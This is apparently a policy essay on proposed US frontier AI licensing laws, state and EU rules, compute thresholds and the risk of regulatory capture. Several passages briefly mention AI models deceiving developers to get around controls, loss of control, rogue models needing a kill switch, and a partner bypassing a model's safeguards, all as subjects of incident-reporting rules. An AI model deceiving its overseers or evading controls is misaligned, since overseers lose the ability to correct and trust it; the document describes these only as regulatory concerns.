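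In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and singled out the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. He argued that a law was needed so that the monitoring would apply to every company.

**The SAFE AI Act** would require government evaluators to test a model before a company released it or deployed it internally. Testing before internal deployment could matter a great deal, because a company may use a new model for months to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it, and an accident in that period could still harm outsiders. Drug companies, by comparison, do not normally use unapproved drugs in their own business.

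The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or the resources it puts into developing them. For example, if CAISI capped each training run at three times the computing power of the developer's previous one, a company whose last model took 10^27 operations could use up to 3 × 10^27 for the next. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on capability, because an inspector can check computing records, while capability tests are often disputed.

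Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's network while carrying out a legitimate task, that company could seek damages from the developer even though the developer had not intended the break-in. A developer could therefore owe damages even after passing every government test.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and would face civil penalties for violations. A safety framework is a company's written plan for identifying serious risks and deciding what to do about them. The sponsors promise due process, and Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text.

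The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later, or in September 2028 if the act became law in March 2027. Until then, the government could stop a dangerous model but would lack most of the routine testing meant to identify one. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

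**The FRONTIER Act** began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill Obernolte and Trahan released in June that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. In July they put its core provisions on frontier models into a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists these provisions as transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency power and limits on state law. Trahan's November revision does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking.

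*FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary of the July version by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would register developers, receive their incident reports, and license the verification organizations that audit them. Developers themselves would not need a license. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum contents of a safety framework and on the licensing and oversight of verification organizations.

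The July version also defined the incidents that developers would have to report, including theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to report a model deceiving them to get around controls, if this happened outside a planned test and made a catastrophe materially more likely. Such definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

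All three proposals have little time left in the current Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### Which developers the rules would cover

Legislators usually decide who counts as a frontier developer by how much computing power a company used to train a model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

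training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in its training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just below the threshold of 10^26 used in California and in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 in about 29 days.

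Whether a rule applies can depend on which computing operations it counts. California includes those from the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from feedback on its results. If these stages added 2 × 10^25 operations to the example above, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the rule would cover the developer.

Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed a threshold set in training operations. But the number of operations is only an indirect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a new model can fall below a fixed threshold even if it is as capable as older models that exceeded it.

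Many of the rules place heavier duties on "large" developers, which they define by money as well as computing power. California's rule covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Under these tests, one company can count as large while another that has trained an equally large model does not.

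| Hypothetical developer with a model above 10^26 operations | Yearly revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Large in California | Large under the July FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established AI company | $5 billion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with early sales | $80 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |
| Software company with a modest AI budget | $600 million | $700 million | Yes | No |
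| Well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale | None | $3 billion | No | No |

The laboratory in the last row does not count as "large" under either test, despite spending $3 billion on AI. Revenue shows roughly how much regulatory work a company can afford, but it is a poor measure of the harm its model could do.

### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Senators have also been negotiating a separate AI safety bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce it as early as the following week. According to Stan, the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, whereas none of the three later bills would override stronger state protections.

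A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harming others. American judges sometimes explain negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, times the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million and remove a 1 percent chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a careful developer would do the testing. But for a new AI model, nobody may have a reliable estimate of the probability of damage. A duty of care lets a developer choose its own precautions, but the developer may not learn whether they were adequate until a court or regulator reviews an accident.

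In a September 16 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), more than a dozen organizations asked senators to let the government write binding safety standards, so that companies could not set their own. They also called for mandatory independent audits and for states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. As of October 9, a reported bill from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was a long way from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). But some Republicans supported emergency powers. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

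### State laws based on disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, describes them in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic information about the model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation,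 but the law does not require the state to approve models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar plan but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The definitions of harm in these laws leave some gaps. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that in California and New York a catastrophic risk has to involve deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. The June draft of the Great American AI Act had no such condition. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to steal $2 billion in thousands of unconnected frauds, the losses might meet the federal definition but not the state one.

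A state might also try to impose conditions on one company through the courts. Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document each model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

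A developer that crosses this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. It does not need the Commission's approval before release. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, fine developers up to the greater of 3 percent of worldwide revenue and €15 million, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The European rules are therefore stricter than California's once a model is on the market, though neither requires a license to release it.

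| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who tests | The developer | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluations |
| Criteria | The developer's published framework | Duties in the law, with a voluntary code of practice showing how to meet them |
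| Main deadline | Publish the required information by the day of release | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
| Appeal | The state must win in court to collect a penalty | Developers can challenge decisions and fines in the EU's courts |
| Fee to release a model | None | None |
| Small developers | Fewer duties below the revenue cutoff | Simpler ways to comply under the code |
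| Open-weight models | No exemption | No exemption, though less risky open models avoid some paperwork |
| Existing models | New release reports only after a substantial modification | Models on sale before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply |

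## Would AI licensing protect today's leading developers?

The bills in Congress would require outside assessments and impose other costs that burden small companies more than large ones, and they would leave several decisions that affect competition to regulators. But they would not let existing AI companies choose their competitors, as guild masters could, or make a newcomer prove that the public needs another model.

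### Protective features in the bills

The most detailed text so far is the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's November revision may change some of its provisions.

| What protected incumbents before | Closest feature of the AI proposals | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry control of standards (licensing boards) | The government sets minimum rules, drawing on industry practice | Partly present |
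| Public-need test (airlines) | None, though assessors would weigh a model's benefits | Absent, unless later rules create one |
| Cap on licenses (broadcasting) | No cap on developers; the SAFE AI Act allows limits on resources | Depends on the regulator |
| Control over connection (telephones) | None | Absent |
| Licensed private judges (credit ratings) | Independent verification organizations | Present; many safeguards depend on later rules |
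| Fixed costs (drugs, toys) | Assessments, reports and fees | Present, but lighter for smaller developers |
| Exemptions for existing products (power plants) | More time for companies that already qualify | Mild and temporary |

Under the July bill, AI companies would have no seats at the new regulator, whereas practicing dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board. The new Under Secretary would have to seek public comment before setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Existing companies would still have some influence, because each developer would choose its own risk thresholds and its framework would have to draw on "widely-accepted" industry practices, many of which today's leading developers wrote. A newcomer that made its models safe in a different way might have to explain why it had not followed those practices.

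Under the July bill, assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The definition does not settle whether they should count all of a model's benefits or only its improvement on models already on sale. Suppose a new model would bring users $10 billion in benefits, only $1 billion more than existing models do, and its expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion. The model would pass if assessors counted all its benefits. If they counted only the improvement, it would fail, even if an older model with the same risks were already on sale. The bill has no public-need test, but counting only the improvement would work much like the need test for airlines. These assessments would apply only to the largest developers, so a start-up would not face the problem until it had grown.

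The SAFE AI Act could create something like a cap on licenses by letting CAISI limit the resources a company puts into development. If CAISI let every company triple the computing power of its previous training run, a leader whose last run used 10^27 operations would stay at least ten times ahead of a rival whose last run used 10^26, provided both trained new models equally often and the leader used its full allowance. A single ceiling of 10^27 operations for every company would let the rival catch up.

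Unlike AT&T, AI developers do not control a network that every rival has to join. But people reach AI through search engines, browsers and app stores, and developers train models on cloud infrastructure, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. A few large technology companies run much of this, and some of them sell their own models. The July bill would neither create nor limit their control over these services.

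Verification organizations are the closest match to an earlier case, that of credit rating agencies, because the largest developers would each hire their own assessor, as bond issuers do. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison and prefers a body like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

The July bill has safeguards that the SEC's early list of rating agencies lacked. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and get their testing plans approved. An organization would lose its license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The GAO would report each year on barriers to entering the verification market. But the organizations would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe,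 so losing the license would be the main penalty for careless work. A developer could also switch from a strict organization to a lenient one unless later rules prevented it.

A shortage of assessors could also favor incumbents. If there were only two licensed assessors and each could handle two clients, established companies would probably take all four places. A fifth very large developer would then have no assessor to hire and could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to comply.

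Developers that already qualified as large when the bill became law would also have a year to comply with most duties, while those that qualified later would have 90 days. This advantage is small because a growing company can tell when it is nearing the threshold. The safety framework would also cover older models, but developers would have to publish a report only on models that were new or substantially modified. The MONITOR Act, which requires approval before release, would protect incumbents more if it let them keep selling existing models without approval.

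### What compliance and a 30-day delay might cost

Paperwork is the easiest cost to estimate. In "How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?" (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate how long a company would need to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. These are rough guesses, and they are for the RAISE Act rather than a licensing law.

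Training costs far more. Ben Cottier, Robi Rahman and colleagues estimated in "The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the July bill, would cost less. It would take about 69 million chip-hours at the chip speed in the earlier example, which comes to $139 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

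The table compares three hypothetical developers using these figures. It also assumes that outside verification costs $20 million a year, and that investors expect a yearly return of 8 percent from the leading developer and 30 percent from the others. During a 30-day delay, the leading developer's older model keeps selling, which limits its lost sales to $100 million. The new laboratory has no other product and loses $20 million. The open-weight developer gives its model away and loses $2 million in hosting and support fees.

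| | Leading developer | New laboratory | Open-weight developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | $1 billion | $139 million | $139 million |
| First-year paperwork | $0.6 million (0.06% of training cost) | $0.6 million (0.4%) | $0.6 million (0.4%) |
| Outside verification, if required | $20 million (2%) | $20 million (14%) | $20 million (14%) |
| Return owed to investors for 30 days | $6 million | $3 million | $3 million |
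| Sales lost in 30 days | $100 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Total cost of the delay | $106 million (11%) | $23 million (17%) | $5 million (4%) |

Paperwork on this scale would not keep out any developer that could afford the training run. Verification might, because the burden would be seven times as heavy for the new laboratory as for the leader. The July bill avoids most of this problem by requiring verification only from companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A law that required it from every developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations would protect incumbents much more.

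The June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the July bill, sponsors set a much lower revenue threshold and added a test of AI spending. The Under Secretary could later raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would spare small companies as training costs rise, but the regulator could not extend the rules to a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

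The cost of a delay depends on whether competitors have to wait too. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, arguing that a model earns good margins only in the few months before competitors catch up. If one developer waits 30 days and its rivals do not, it loses part of that period. If everyone waits, new models keep their order of release and much of the loss disappears. But a company with a model already on sale gets an extra month without a new competitor, while a start-up keeps paying staff and rent.

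The open-weight developer would lose little money by waiting, but it cannot take back a model once people have copied it. Under the July bill, an emergency order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but it could not erase copies on thousands of other people's computers. If a regulator approved only models that their developers could withdraw, no open-weight model could qualify.

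### The case against licensing

Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls that broadcast licenses were supposed to bring diverse voices, competition and fairness. The industry got the related duties weakened or removed but kept its protection from competitors. Wheeler also doubts a license could control who uses AI. The FCC once shut down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he thinks free open models would make "pirate AI" just as easy.

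Wheeler still wants a new agency that would set standards for AI's effects and apply them to every provider. He compares these standards to the FCC's limits on radio signals from electronic products, which even the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet. His experience is more relevant to a system with a fixed number of exclusive licenses than to an AI license that any number of companies could hold.

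In "Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks" (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that as training gets cheaper, people who ignore the license will be able to build powerful models. They recommended that governments strengthen defenses against misuse instead. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the market. If most products relied on a few models, a single flaw could affect them all.

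Other critics focus on who writes the rules. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites Adam Thierer, an analyst there, who holds that AI incumbents often write regulation themselves. It adds that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta published open-weight models and had its own commercial reasons to oppose limits on them.

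Some free-market critics would accept a mild enough federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a single federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it replaced a costly patchwork of state laws. After the midterm elections, Londono called for "light-touch" regulation that could survive a presidential veto in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026).

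### The case for a power to block

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares frontier models to airplanes, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designers or operators make mistakes. He had earlier favored transparency laws because he thought detailed rules might miss the real dangers. He changed his view after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten important computer systems.

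Amodei wants third parties to test advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. His proposal would let the government block a model only for those risks, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

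Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The details of Anthropic's proposal only partly support that accusation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules to models above 10^25 operations, but only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Most start-ups would be exempt. The companies most likely to suffer are well-funded newcomers, which could cross the spending threshold before selling anything.

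The bills' sponsors also say they are targeting the largest companies. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also supports a power to block. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) describes a proposal for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing.

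Some lawyers and policy writers want a statute because they think the government already licenses AI informally. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get permission. His complaint points toward publishing the requirements before companies apply, which is also how the FCC opened the telephone market. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) similarly calls on Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

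Before joining the government, Ball co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), which proposed a different kind of law that would regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or their uses. Small laboratories would be exempt, even if one had a dangerous model. Ball has an interest in the outcome because he has since moved to OpenAI to lead a policy team (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

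Carpenter had modeled how drug approval can favor established companies. "An FDA for AI?" (2024), which he wrote with Carson Ezell, concluded that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI poorly if regulators simply copied it. Developers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval, while a pill stays the same. Nobody can reliably estimate the odds of some AI harms, whereas drug trials measure fairly well-defined ones. AI's risks can also spread beyond the user, and several companies may share responsibility for one product. Carpenter and Ezell still thought that better tests and experience with milder rules could make approval regulation more workable.

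### How AI companies have tried to influence the rules

Kevin Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). Of these, 15 described companies influencing which issues policymakers considered, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. The interviews record informed opinion and don't establish how much companies changed any law.

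Weak rules save every developer money, including entrants, while barriers to entry help only companies already in the market. Most of the evidence so far concerns weak rules. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The lobbying took place in 2022, the year before Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency. Roll Call reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to what it called the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

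A draft bill that Anthropic had been proposing to lawmakers leaked in October 2026. It would have protected developers from regulators more than from new competitors. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that evaluators could certify themselves, although the company's public framework had called for standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safe models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes.

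AI executives disagree about how AI should be regulated. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities firms. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law under SEC supervision.

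An AI regulator modeled on FINRA could protect incumbents more than the three bills would. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to belong to FINRA. If AI developers had to join a similar body before releasing a model, membership would become a license, and existing companies could help set the conditions. Outside supervision would matter for the same reason it did for the North Carolina dentists.

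Companies and their executives have also spent money on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced more than $100 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety rules. Hiring is another way to influence policy, and Anthropic says every major AI company has recruited policy experts from both parties and recent administrations.

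Antitrust law limits how closely AI companies can cooperate. An exemption could let them agree to slow down while they fix a safety problem, but it could also let them restrict supply, much as trucking companies used their exemption to set rates together. The July FRONTIER Act does not include an antitrust exemption.

None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Congress has not passed any of these bills, so there is no policy to test for a shift toward the industry. Still, the lobbying gives lawmakers a reason to look for expertise elsewhere. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

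### Favoring or punishing a single company

Officials can also use a safety power against one incumbent, which helps its rivals whether or not they asked for it. The June export-control order against Anthropic raised this concern. According to Rozenshtein, the government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities.

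Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. This doesn't prove the order was punishment, since the security concern may have been real. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a suspicion that senior officials were picking favorites, and reports that Thierer saw the order as a significant step toward politicizing AI. LeCun blamed Amodei's own warnings for the order. The restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, so no public ruling settled who was right.

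Older regulators also favored some companies over others, as Postmaster General Brown did with airmail contracts. But Stigler's theory does little to explain why a government would act against one of an industry's largest companies, and rules that limit the industry's influence would not prevent such action. Published criteria, equal treatment of similar models, and a right to appeal would be better protections.

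The July FRONTIER Act includes some of these. The Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and a company could get a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the restriction. Final orders would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could still cite a different ground.

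The Secretary could also issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and during that time courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, 45 days is a quarter of that period, so an unjustified order could do serious damage even if it never became final.

Stronger protection for companies makes it harder to stop a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the Commerce Department would have needed a court's permission to block a release, and the judge would not have deferred to the department's view. Hashim reports that the court would have had to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. As a compromise, the government could be allowed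 to block a model immediately, and courts could be allowed to review the order within days.

### Where the comparison with older industries weakens

High training costs already limit entry to frontier AI. Regulators were often the main obstacle keeping cheaper airlines off busy routes, but a company that cannot raise $139 million for a training run will not enter frontier AI even without a licensing requirement. Licensing would therefore change little for most would-be developers. It would matter more to the few companies that could afford to compete. In a market with five leading developers, keeping out a sixth could leave prices noticeably higher.

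Progress in training methods may also let entrants avoid the rules, which would help competition but not necessarily safety. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, far below the July bill's threshold.

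Competition from foreign and open-weight developers limits how much a license can protect American incumbents. A business can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own computers, an option with no equivalent for airline passengers in 1970. If licensed companies raised their prices, some customers would switch. Customers would lose this protection if the government also banned foreign models. Such a ban could have real security benefits, but it would otherwise resemble the oil import quota that Stigler criticized.

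The possible harm is also much larger than in most of the earlier cases. Licensing that cost users $5 billion a year by keeping out rivals would still be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Much of that loss would fall on people who had never used the model, so certification and informed buyers could not prevent it.

This argument can justify a costly rule, but it can also make a useless one look worthwhile, because nobody can observe a change of half a percentage point in the risk of an event that has never happened. Researchers could compare maternal deaths in states that licensed midwives with those in states that did not. For AI, they will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often assessors find serious faults before release and how often dangerous incidents occur afterward.
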